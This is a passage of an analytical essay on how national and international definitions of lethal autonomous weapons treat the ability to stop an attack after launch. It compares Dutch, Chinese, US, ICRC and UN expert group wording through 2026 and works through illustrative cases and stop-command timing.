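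She suggests that China wanted credit for supporting a ban while staying free to build autonomous weapons, and perhaps also wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. She links this to the Chinese military's idea of "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain and discredit an adversary. As further evidence, she cites a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. China's ban would not cover such weapons, because a weapon that distinguishes its targets does not kill indiscriminately.

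China would give up little under the ban it proposed, but that does not establish why it proposed it. Kania herself thinks the Chinese military is unlikely to release weapons it cannot control, because it has a command culture of centralised control and distrust even of human subordinates who act independently. A government with such a military could sincerely oppose weapons that nobody can stop, while also recognising that it would lose little by banning them. The United States and Russia rejected any ban in 2018, so China was offering slightly more than they were.

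### China's position in 2025 and 2026

China's recent statements are more general. In October 2025, its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states had reached consensus on a working characterisation of LAWS and the scope of regulation. The following month, its *Working paper* (2025) for the annual meeting of the CCW's parties called for a balance between legitimate military needs and humanitarian concerns. Neither document repeats the five characteristics.

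This silence does not mean China has abandoned them. Mako found the cumulative threshold unchanged in China's contributions to the GGE through 2025, and saw no shift by early 2026. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to a summary published by Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). His statement is close to the 2022 description of acceptable weapons, but does not explicitly include the power to suspend them.

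In September 2026 China joined the consensus on the GGE's report, which it also welcomed in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises LAWS by what they can do without human intervention, so China has accepted, at least for these talks, a description that also covers weapons a human can stop. This meets part of the condition China set in 2025. States have still not agreed on which weapons to prohibit, and China could bring back the five characteristics when they decide.

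China's votes don't make clear whether it will. It abstained in October 2026 when 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations, as it had on a similar resolution the year before. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A month later, at the review conference, China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were ready to accept one, according to *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici"* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relayed a report by *The Guardian*.

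## How do other definitions deal with the power to stop the weapon?

Most other definitions of autonomous weapons contain nothing as explicit as the Dutch clause or China's "impossibility for termination". A few states have come close by describing weapons that have no contact with people. The UN rapporteur Christof Heyns, the ICRC and many scholars do not mention stopping the weapon in their definitions, while the US Department of Defense expressly includes weapons that a human can override. In September 2026 the GGE adopted a description of LAWS that covers a weapon whether or not anyone can stop it.

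### Weapons with no human link

France came closest to the Dutch condition. In a paper for the CCW's expert meeting of April 2016, it described LAWS as weapons with no link to the military chain of command, for either communication or control. An operator usually needs a link to call a weapon off, so the French and Dutch conditions mostly cover the same weapons. One exception is a drone that sends pictures to its base but accepts no commands. It meets the Dutch condition because nobody can stop it, but not the French one, because it still communicates with its base.

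In 2022 France, the Netherlands and five other European states used similar language, but only for the weapons they wanted to ban. Their joint paper called on states to outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General similarly recommended a treaty against LAWS "that function without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with IHL. The quoted phrase would be redundant if every LAWS functioned without oversight.

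"Completely outside human control" is vaguer than "no link". Whether it describes a Harpy depends on whether the commander's choice of area and time counts as control, and AIV/CAVV had argued in 2015 that it does. The seven states could therefore agree on the phrase without agreeing on whether it covers the Harpy, the best-known example.

Lundgren and Wood argue that a basic definition should not settle later debates in advance, as it does if its notion of autonomy makes the weapon impossible to control. If a LAWS has no link to its commanders by definition, hardly anyone will defend using one. They also object to definitions written so that no weapon yet meets them. They cite a 2017 British doctrine paper, which defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend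 to develop any. The British condition concerned the machine's intelligence, but a condition about human links can also let a government renounce the weapon without giving anything up.

This objection is much weaker against the 2022 joint paper. A ban should cover weapons that are hard to justify, as long as the other rules cover everything else.

### Definitions that leave stopping out

Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council used the term "lethal autonomous robotics" for armed robots that, after someone activates them, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from a human. He thought the important element was the robot's autonomous "choice" in selecting a target and using lethal force. He included no condition about what a human could do afterwards.

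The ICRC's older definition covers any weapon system with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe quotes it in a draft resolution, along with the ICRC's explanation of "select" and "attack". Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

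Both definitions use the word "can", so they cover the Goalkeeper even while its operator watches. But because neither mentions supervision, readers have been able to add their own limits, as AIV/CAVV did when they claimed that their narrower definition reflected both. The Parliamentary Assembly inferred from the ICRC's wording that LAWS exclude remote-controlled weapons and "automatic" ones that follow a programmed process. The first exclusion follows from the definition, but the second is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own view that landmines are crude autonomous weapons.

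Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, the academics who founded ICRAC, described weapons in a 2013 editorial that select and engage targets without further human intervention "once launched". Unlike the Dutch definition, which also starts from launch, theirs does not require that the attack then be unstoppable. The word "launched" suits a loitering munition better than a ship's gun such as the Goalkeeper. Nobody launches the gun, and its shells do not select targets, so "launched" has to mean something like "activated" for the definition to cover it.

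Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the predominant view as covering weapons capable of selecting and engaging targets "without contemporaneous human input". The word "contemporaneous" is useful because it makes clear that programming the weapon and deciding to deploy it don't count as input. The definition leaves open whether a supervisor's silence counts, but this matters little here because a weapon that is *capable* of attacking without input qualifies whatever its supervisor does.

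### Definitions that include weapons a human can override

The American directive makes clear that a weapon can count as autonomous even if its operators can override it. Its definition opens with a sentence almost identical to Heyns's, then adds that the term "includes, but is not limited to, operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which are designed to let operators do this. Lundgren and Wood still quoted this 2023 wording as the department's definition in November 2026.

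The directive classifies supervised weapons by their design, so a supervised weapon stays in that class even if its override fails or an enemy jams its link. Under a definition that depends on whether anyone can stop the attack, such a failure might turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one mid-mission.

The department could also accept a broad definition, because the definition mostly determines which of the department's rules apply to a weapon. The directive's text, which CNAS (2023) published with comments, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and both lethal and non-lethal force, so a weapon that falls outside the definition of autonomy may still fall under the directive. States negotiating a ban have more at stake, because a broad definition could prohibit weapons they already own.

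Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared existing definitions in 2022 and then proposed their own. They too state explicitly that autonomous weapons, once deployed, can operate "with or without some forms of human control", and that the human may be in, on or out of the loop.

Taddeo and Blanchard's definition can cover a weapon with a human in the loop, which in the scheme that AIV/CAVV used means that the human selects the target. They require that the weapon be able to "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent's intervention. Because of the "or", a machine that performs only the attack by itself could qualify. On this point their definition is broader than the American one. A weapon can meet it even if a human chooses the target and can stop the attack.

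### The "standard" and "demanding" views

Lundgren and Wood nevertheless treat Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as narrow. They sort definitions into a "standard" view, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, and a "demanding" view, which adds further requirements. They place the definitions of the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch under the standard view, and use Taddeo and Blanchard's as their main example of the demanding view.

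They consider the standard view too broad for most purposes. It includes anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines. Read literally, it would include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them tailored propaganda. They also object that the word "can" excludes a weapon that has temporarily broken down. They would rather define the weapon by what its makers designed it to do, but they accept that a broad definition may be useful for setting fundamental norms or discussing basic concerns about control and oversight.

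Taddeo and Blanchard also require the machine to be an "artificial agent" that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, the rules by which it passes from one state to another. It must also be deployed to use physical force. Lundgren and Wood reply that an armed drone would then stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its owners sent it out only to observe. More seriously, they argue that nobody could lawfully use a weapon that rewrites its own program. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law, and they think testing could not establish this for a weapon that keeps changing. The definition would then lead directly to a ban, even though Taddeo and Blanchard wanted it to be neutral.

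Taddeo and Blanchard do not require a weapon to learn, though the argument about testing is plausible for weapons that learn in the field. They write that a weapon "may also" change its transition rules, which makes that ability optional. A loitering munition that switches from searching to diving arguably changes its internal state without learning anything, and engineers can test it in the ordinary way, so the definition leaves room for lawful weapons.

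Lundgren and Wood's two views do not correspond to the two sides of the dispute over stopping. Taddeo and Blanchard require more of the machine than the Pentagon does, but their definition applies whether or not a human can intervene. By contrast, a simple munition could qualify under the AIV/CAVV's 2015 definition as long as nobody could call it back. Lundgren and Wood recommend starting from a basic definition and adding terms for each purpose. A drafter who needed a rule for weapons that nobody can stop could then name them as a subclass without changing what "autonomous" means.

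### How the expert group drafted its description

In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, Wyatt called the lack of a complete definition one of the major obstacles to an effective international response. From 2024 the GGE tried to provide one through a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed to describe a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. The Congressional Research Service (2025) considered this similar to the US definition. The verbs remained in dispute, and Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that delegations discussed an ICRC proposal on the weapon's critical functions on the last day of their September 2025 session.

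The December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) referred to systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. A weapon now had to be able to do all three, which could matter for a landmine, since it reacts to any sufficient weight and arguably identifies nothing. The draft added that a system still counts as a LAWS if a human has set the parameters of its targets, or if people can use it without killing anyone. It also left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The draft addressed stopping a weapon only among the measures of human control, where it recommended timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism.

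The group debated the description again at its final session. According to an automatic transcript from 1 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a new proposal from the chair had replaced "can identify" with wording about components that "operate together to identify". Israel liked the change because it tied the components more closely to their functions. The United Kingdom wanted "can" back, and Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa agreed.

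They were mainly worried about lethality. Norway argued that without "can", the clarification about weapons used without killing anyone would have no effect. But the word also makes clear that the definition covers supervised weapons such as the Patriot. If the text had described only what the components do, rather than what they can do, a state might have argued that a battery whose operator sometimes steps in does not work "without intervention".

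### What the group adopted in September 2026

The report adopted at the UN talks in early September 2026, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, describes LAWS as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by "a human being operating the system". The engagement must also be one "that results in loss of life". The main sentence of the December draft had no such phrase.

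"Capable of" has the same effect as "can", so a weapon can be a LAWS whether or not it can be stopped. The Harpy and the Patriot both qualify if they meet the condition on lethality. None of the first eleven delegations to speak on 1 September mentioned a power to stop, including China, which had made it one of its five characteristics.

The new condition on lethality probably excludes few weapons. Belgium had feared that a reference to lethal force would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones, and Denmark noted that IHL has no criterion of lethality for weapons. Lundgren and Wood, by contrast, think the definition is far too broad, because a system built only to destroy objects is still "capable of" causing deaths, for instance when debris falls on an inhabited area. The literal wording supports them. Stop Killer Robots had a different objection, telling Reuters that states had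 substantially diluted the text in the last hours (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

### Targets that a human has chosen

The text debated on 1 September contained an exclusion that the December draft lacked. A system would not be a LAWS if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". Norway read the exclusion narrowly, saying it would cover an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, or a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. It would not cover a whole category such as "enemy vehicles", or three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had chosen each of them.

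The exclusion closely resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The description of LAWS would therefore not cover a fire-and-forget missile, even if nobody could recall it, but it would still cover a Harpy, because its operators choose only a type of target.

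Delegations disagreed about whether it was enough for people to choose the target. The chair had proposed that personnel must also determine "the moment of engagement". Israel objected that people have already made the critical judgement once they determine the target. China said that since the First World War armies have used weapons that activate passively, presumably meaning mines, whose operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. It feared that the addition would class many non-autonomous weapons as LAWS. The United States suggested "timing of attack" instead, while the United Kingdom, supported by Norway, Canada, Denmark and South Africa, preferred "circumstances".

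The debate came closest to the worry behind the termination criterion when it turned to whether personnel must determine the circumstances of an attack as well as its target. Suppose an operator sends a drone to find one particular lorry, and the drone searches for six hours with no radio link. The lorry may be parked beside a school when the drone finds it. This drone is not a LAWS if the exclusion depends only on a human choosing the target, but it probably is one if personnel must also determine the circumstances of the attack. Singapore objected that nobody can determine circumstances such as the weather or the enemy's actions, and proposed, with South Korea's support, that personnel "take into account the anticipated circumstances" instead. That requirement would be easier to meet, but the drone might again not count as a LAWS, since its operator could have considered the likely surroundings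 and still been wrong.

All these proposals concerned what people decide before the engagement, and none made the exclusion depend on whether someone could call the drone back. If the adopted report kept the exclusion in any of these forms, the power to stop the weapon matters as little to the exclusion as to the main sentence.

The description may still change. In the debate recorded by the United Nations, the chair explained that the group had asked the review conference to endorse its report without prejudice to later discussions. In November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). A state that wanted to exempt its supervised air defences could use that time to ask for another exclusion.

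| Definition | Deciding words or condition | Does it cover a weapon that a human can stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, 2016 | No link to the military chain of command | No, if stopping the weapon requires a link |
| Seven European states, 2022 (weapons to outlaw) | Completely outside human control | Probably not |
| Heyns, 2013 | "can select and engage targets without further intervention" | Yes, by implication |
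| ICRC, older wording | "autonomy in its critical functions" | Yes, by implication |
| Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow, 2013 | No further human intervention "once launched" | Yes, by implication |
| US Department of Defense, 2023 | Includes "operator-supervised" weapons | Yes, expressly |
| Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022 | "with or without some forms of human control" | Yes, expressly |
| GGE, 2026 | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Yes, by implication |

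## Why do definitions keep asking whether an attack can be stopped, and is it a good test?

Dutch policy no longer uses the termination criterion, and the GGE did without it in 2026. Governments still return to the idea whenever they try to say which autonomous weapons are intolerable, as when seven European states wrote of weapons "completely outside human control". Its defenders have good reasons, though critics suspect some governments of less admirable ones. Most of the reasons support special caution with weapons that nobody can stop, which is a weaker conclusion than that a weapon must be impossible to stop to count as "autonomous".

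### What the criterion is good for

One argument for the criterion is that it singles out weapons for which a planning error cannot be corrected later. AIV/CAVV point out that, with an autonomous weapon, people decide to use force when they deploy and activate it. If nobody can stop the attack afterwards, that decision is final. The commander must therefore know by then how likely the weapon is to misread the signals from its sensors, whether the limits in its software leave room for false targets, and under what conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. AIV/CAVV do not expressly offer this argument as a defence of their clause, but it is the closest their 2015 report comes to one.

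The criterion separates supervised weapons from unsupervised ones. The argument for this distinction is that a supervisor can correct faults that no designer foresaw. AIV/CAVV mention the early Mars rovers, which NASA could have made fully autonomous. NASA chose a design that people could correct, because a single fault might otherwise have ended a costly mission. The argument is stronger for weapons because their faults can kill people.

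Whether an attack can be stopped also seems to be a yes-or-no question. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, notes that there is no universally accepted standard for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. Finding out whether a weapon accepts a stop command is usually easier than placing it on that spectrum. But the Pentagon's definitions also avoid the spectrum because, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), they rest on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A drafter can therefore avoid measuring a machine's intelligence without mentioning termination, and needs the stop criterion only to separate supervised weapons from unsupervised ones.

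The criterion also directly addresses many people's fear of losing control of these weapons. In July 2015 more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that are beyond meaningful human control. AIV/CAVV describe how control might be lost if several autonomous weapons reacted to each other faster than people could follow. They cite a comparison with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 10% within minutes after a large trader had used an algorithm to sell a huge number of shares. The market soon recovered, but deaths in a "flash war" could not be reversed. People who worry about this think a definition should cover whether the weapon can be stopped, because being unable to stop it is the danger that makes them want a definition.

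The ICRC describes the danger in terms of unpredictability rather than whether an attack can be stopped. At the UN conference of November 2026, it called autonomous weapons "unpredictable" and contrasted them with a bullet, whose trajectory is distinct and predictable, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nobody can stop a bullet either, so the contrast does not depend on the power to stop. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) emphasizes that users probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The criterion covers only the power to stop an attack, not this knowledge. A gunner knows where his shell will land but cannot recall it, while a supervisor may have a working stop button and no idea what the weapon is about to hit.

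### Protecting air defences and renouncing what nobody owns

The criterion can also keep existing defensive weapons out of a ban. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised autonomous modes, for attacks that leave a human too little time to respond. AIV/CAVV argue that such systems deal with very specific threats in simple surroundings, so the risk of unforeseen side effects is very small. A ban that included them would expose sailors and soldiers to missiles while sparing few civilians, and the states that own the systems would probably refuse to join it. The signatories of the 2015 letter may have limited their demand to *offensive* weapons for similar reasons.

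China openly gave a version of this reason in 2022, when it argued that a general prohibition could undermine legitimate defence. But it was defending all five of its characteristics together, not just the one about termination. The Dutch clause has the same protective effect, though its drafters did not give that as a reason.

A narrow definition also lets a government reject a category of weapon that it does not field. Governments seldom give this as a reason, but it has some merit. States find it easier to renounce a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, and a promise that is easy to make today may still bind them when the weapon becomes tempting. According to AFP's *‘A moral red line’?*, France rejects lethal autonomous weapon systems but permits "partially autonomous" ones, over which a commander must have "appropriate control". Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence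 ministry told AFP that the scope of this control varies with the system and the operational context. This policy lets France renounce lethal autonomous weapon systems, but it also leaves France some freedom to decide which weapons belong to the permitted category.

Critics infer more self-serving motives. Lundgren and Wood think the United Kingdom's 2017 definition, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", appears designed to let the country declare that it rejects autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls China's position comfortable and nearly free of risk, because requiring a weapon to show all five characteristics exempts many systems that China is developing.

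These inferences are plausible, but they rest on who benefits from a definition. Every government has a stake in the wording, and a government can benefit from a definition it sincerely believes in. The United States long thought the GGE needed no working definition, because IHL applies to every weapon. It later came to believe that delegations disagreed about the outcome of the talks partly because they had different weapons in mind. Lundgren and Wood ask the parties to be open about the political aims they pursue through a definition, which seems more useful than guessing at them. A definition proposed for selfish reasons may still sort weapons sensibly, so the criterion has to be tested on particular cases.

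### Seven weapons under four definitions

The table below applies the Dutch definition of 2015, China's 2022 description of weapons to be banned, the American definition of 2023 and the GGE's description of 2026. It assumes the following:

- The crew of the homing missile has chosen its target.
- The loitering munition searches an area for radars.
- The mine is an anti-personnel mine without a remote switch.
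- The drone selects its own targets and has a stop command, but an enemy jams its radio link in mid-flight.
- None of the seven weapons learns.

| Weapon | Dutch | Chinese | American | GGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artillery shell | No | No | No | No |
| Homing missile | No; a human chose the target | No | No; semi-autonomous | No; a human chose the target |
| Loitering munition without an abort capability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
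| The same munition with an abort capability | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's close-in gun with an override | No | No | Yes; operator-supervised | Yes, if its fire can cause loss of life |
| Landmine | Arguably, if a weight counts as a "predefined criterion" | No, though it arguably has four of the five characteristics | Literally yes, though the directive exempts mines from its rules | Doubtful, since a mine arguably identifies nothing |
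| Drone with a jammed link | No in the English text; arguably yes in the later Dutch wording | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can stop the shell or the homing missile, but no definition covers them, because neither selects its own target. So even in the Dutch definition, the termination criterion is only a second condition, which excludes weapons that can be stopped from the class of weapons that select their own targets.

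The two loitering munitions show how much this test excludes. They can have the same sensors, software and warhead, and differ only in a radio receiver. If the operator of the second munition never sends the stop command, both fly the same pattern and destroy the same radar, but only the first is an autonomous weapon under the Dutch definition. A defender of the definition could reply that a car without brakes differs from a car whose driver happens not to brake. That difference matters when deciding whether to allow the car on the road, but both vehicles are cars, and in the same way both munitions can be autonomous even if only one should be permitted.

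China's answer is no for every weapon in the table. None of them has "evolution", so removing termination from China's list would not change any answer. The mine comes closest to China's ban, although it is the simplest autonomous machine of the seven. It meets the termination criterion better than almost any modern weapon because it can remain dangerous and impossible to call off for years. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told AFP that such mines count as autonomous in the sense that a footstep sets them off, which is hard to reconcile with the GGE's verb "identify".

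The Dutch definition is usually narrower than the American one, but not always. CNAS (2021) describes two-stage munitions in which a guided carrier releases submunitions over a group of targets that a human has selected. Each submunition then selects and attacks one target in the group by itself. The American directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because the operator chose the group. But each submunition may be an autonomous weapon under a literal reading of the Dutch definition, since it selects a target that matches set criteria and nobody can call it back. AIV/CAVV themselves placed sensor-fused weapons close to the Harpy. So the two definitions also differ on how precisely a human must choose the target for the choice to count as the human's.

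### Ordinary weapons that nobody can recall

Weapons that cannot be stopped after launch are very common. CNAS traces American weapons with autonomous functions back eight decades. The heat-seeking AIM-9 missile, for instance, entered combat in 1958, and many such fire-and-forget weapons accept no commands after launch. If being impossible to stop were enough to make a weapon autonomous, most of the world's ammunition would count.

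Defenders of the criterion can reply that nobody has proposed using it alone, and the first two rows of the table support them. But they must then accept that target selection separates the Harpy from an artillery shell, so selection may be the essential feature. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. In a longer paper, Sari (2026) cites definitions from the Pentagon, the ICRC and the GGE's chair, all of which mention selecting and engaging targets.

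A better defence is that target selection by the weapon and the inability to stop it are worse together than apart. A Harpy's operators do not know which radar it will strike, and circumstances have more time to change during its flight than during a shell's. If the operators cannot stop it, they cannot act on anything they learn during the flight. But this explanation also suggests, as the organisation Article 36 argued, that the danger grows with the length of the search, the size of the area and the breadth of the target description. A drafter who accepts it has a reason to limit these three factors directly, and the termination criterion does not measure any of them.

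### What the criterion leaves out

A strike in Ukraine shows the opposite problem. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of a Russian drone that hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three civilians. Human operators directed the drone towards the gas station. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia computer and software that appears to have used visual recognition to pick out a specific target, probably the propane tanks.

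These findings concern what selected the target. To apply the Dutch definition, an investigator would also need to know whether the operators could still have called off the attack. If they could, the drone was not an autonomous weapon in the Dutch sense, and a treaty built on that definition would not cover a machine that chose what to hit and killed three people. Under the American definition, an investigator would have to decide whether sending a drone to a gas station counts as selecting the target. That question at least concerns how the target was chosen, which is what made the strike newsworthy.

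Leaving out supervised weapons also discards evidence. Before its expert meeting of March 2016, the ICRC argued that experience with existing weapons can show where to set the limits on autonomy and what kind of human control the law requires. AIV/CAVV found in 2015 that humans were in or on the loop for every armed autonomous system except the Harpy and a few comparable ones. Their definition therefore excludes the weapons that provide most of this experience.

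Supporters of a narrow definition can answer that weapons outside it are still subject to the law. According to a UN transcript, Russia told the review conference's preparatory committee that IHL already applies fully to such weapons, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control over them. This answer is adequate if the definition only identifies which weapons to ban. It is much weaker if the definition sets the scope of a whole treaty, because a treaty that covered only weapons without supervisors could not provide the rules on testing, training and supervision that supervised guns need.

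### Design or circumstances

Whether anyone can stop a weapon often depends on the situation. Operators can lose the ability through jamming or in other ways, and they can also give it up or take it back. The South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun, for example, has a fully automatic mode and a frequently used mode in which humans keep full control over firing. A US working paper published by the United Nations (2019) makes the related point that how legal requirements apply to an attack could depend on how the commander uses the weapon's autonomous functions. If the legal category followed the circumstances too closely, a drone might move in and out of it several times in one flight.

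Drafters can avoid this by referring to the weapon's design. The American directive does so for supervised weapons, and Lundgren and Wood add "if properly functioning" to their definition so that a broken weapon stays in its category. A termination clause could likewise cover only weapons that could not be stopped even when everything was working. The jammed drone would then still count as a stoppable weapon that had failed. Lawyers could classify it before use, and an enemy could not change its legal status by jamming it.

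But suppose a commander sends the drone into an area where he knows the enemy jams every signal. He cannot stop it there, even though it was designed to be stoppable. The Dutch phrase about launching a weapon "on the understanding that" nobody can stop the attack is odd in other cases, but it gives the more sensible answer here because it depends on what the commander expects. The drawback is that the same drone would be autonomous on one mission and not on the next. Lundgren and Wood reject such shifts when they criticise Taddeo and Blanchard for making a weapon's status depend on the purpose of its deployment.

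The choice depends on what the rule is for. A rule about which weapons a state may build or buy has to refer to their design, since nobody knows in advance the circumstances in which they will be used. If the rule is about whether a commander may launch, it should refer to what he knew and expected. A single clause in a definition can hardly do both, and the Dutch clause seems better suited to judging the launch.

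### A stop button that nobody can use

Suppose a ship's gun opens fire eight seconds after it detects an aircraft, and the operator needs twelve seconds to recognise the aircraft as an airliner. The gun has a stop button that works in every test, but the operator would always press it too late to save the airliner. If such a button is enough to make an attack stoppable, the gun is not an autonomous weapon under the Dutch definition. Removing the button would make it one, although the passengers would be no worse off.

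The incentives this test creates are a bigger problem than how it classifies weapons. As under China's proposed ban, a manufacturer could escape the rule by adding a stop command, without giving the operator better information, more time or fewer weapons to watch. De Roucy-Rochegonde raises a similar worry in AFP about software that recommends targets, asking what supervision would ensure that an operator exercises real judgement rather than rubber-stamping the machine's choice. An operator who almost never presses a stop button may likewise be approving whatever the weapon does.

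Drafters could exclude useless stop buttons by requiring an *effective* power to stop. Laws often contain words like "effective", and courts manage to apply them. But it is hard to see how the criterion could be both a reliable sign of human control and easy to check, which is its main attraction. An inspector can quickly establish whether a weapon accepts a stop command. To judge whether the command is effective, the inspector would have to study reaction times, displays, workload and the speed of the likely targets, and then decide how often an operator must succeed. That is close to the dispute over "meaningful human control", a phrase that China rejected in 2016 as too vague.

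### Can the criterion be neutral?

Lundgren and Wood offer a more general way to judge a definition. They distinguish definitions that try to capture the true nature of a thing from definitions that solve a practical problem, and for man-made objects such as weapons they put usefulness first. A base definition, on which people can build more specific ones, should be as accurate as possible, useful, and acceptable to both scientists and others. It should also be neutral in three respects:

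- *Non-prejudicial*: it should not unduly settle later debates, such as whether the weapon is lawful.
- *Time-neutral*: drafters should not design it so that the weapon does not yet exist.
- *Use-neutral*: it should not tie the technology to one use, such as killing people as opposed to destroying equipment.

The termination criterion easily passes the test of use-neutrality, since whether people can stop a weapon does not depend on its targets. The GGE's description is less use-neutral because it requires loss of life. The Dutch definition is also time-neutral because it covers the Harpy, which already exists. China's list seems to fail that test in practice, since it is hard to name a weapon with all five characteristics, though China has not said it intended this. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had a related aim and said his group's description was meant to "withstand the test of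 time".

It is harder to say whether the criterion is non-prejudicial. Lundgren and Wood count a view of autonomy as prejudicial if it makes the weapon impossible to control. The Dutch definition does that only if control requires the power to stop the weapon. AIV/CAVV thought in 2015 that it did not, but seemed to think in 2021 that it did (Advisory Council on International Affairs, 2021). On the later view, calling a weapon fully autonomous already condemns it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the definition is neutral until they have decided whether humans must be able to stop an attack, which is a question a neutral definition was supposed to leave open.

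Lundgren and Wood accept that the right definition may sometimes have to bias the debate, but they prefer a neutral one when a reasonable one exists. The American and GGE definitions are reasonable alternatives because they identify autonomous weapons without mentioning termination. The termination criterion therefore works badly as part of the basic meaning of "autonomous weapon".

As with the seven European states' proposal, this objection is much weaker against a narrower category that states intend to restrict. Lundgren and Wood themselves suggest a refined definition for weapons that rewrite their own programs, so that states can ban them in advance. They list other refinements, such as whether a weapon attacks people or objects, whether it can move and whether it belongs to a swarm. None of these concerns whether a human can stop the weapon, but Lundgren and Wood say the list is incomplete.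 A drafter could take their base definition and add "that no human can stop after activation". The ship's gun and both loitering munitions would all be autonomous weapon systems, and a stricter rule could apply to the munition that has no abort capability.

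## What does it take to stop a weapon after launch?

Stopping a weapon in battle takes more than a working stop command. A person has to see that something is wrong, for example that a bus has pulled up beside the target, then decide to stop the attack and send the command. The command has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to be able to carry it out. If any of these steps fails, the weapon strikes as it would have without a stop command.

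Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five links holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The whole chain holds about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A radio that never failed would raise this only to about 66%. In a real war the links would not fail independently, because a large attack tends to bring both jamming and an overworked operator. The chain would probably break most often during large attacks, when someone most needs it.

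### The time budget

A stop command is useful only if it takes effect before the weapon reaches its target:

*Time to spare = (distance left ÷ speed) − (time to notice + decide + transmit + respond)*

"Respond" here means the time the weapon needs to turn away or disarm itself. The distance is how far the weapon is from its target when the problem becomes visible, not at launch. In the table below, this distance is assumed to be 2,000 metres. Noticing the problem takes three seconds, deciding takes five, and transmitting and responding take one each, for a total of ten. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

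| Weapon | Speed | Time to impact | Time to spare | Distance at which a stop command becomes useless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small quadcopter | 15 m/s | 133 s | 123 s | Problem appears within 150 m |
| Loitering munition in a dive | 80 m/s | 25 s | 15 s | Within 800 m |
| Fast missile | 1,000 m/s | 2 s | None; 8 s too late | Within 10,000 m |

A long flight does not help the operator stop an attack if the problem appears at the end. A munition may circle for hours under perfect supervision, but if a bus arrives at the target when the munition is diving and 500 metres away, the operator has about six seconds to stop the attack and needs ten. Something similar happened in Serbia in 1999, when a passenger train came onto the Grdelica bridge as a NATO missile was about to hit the bridge.

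The decision can easily take longer than all the other steps combined. If the operator has to ask a superior, and this takes a minute instead of five seconds, the diving munition must be more than five kilometres from its target when the problem appears to be stopped in time. A commander can shorten the decision by authorising the operator in advance to break off an attack for certain reasons. Radio delay adds time in both directions, because the operator sees an old picture and the command then takes time to travel back. With a delay of two seconds each way, the munition travels 320 metres in the four seconds lost.

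A munition that turns away from its target needs room to turn, while one that only disarms its warhead needs less room but still crashes into whatever is below.

### One operator and ten munitions

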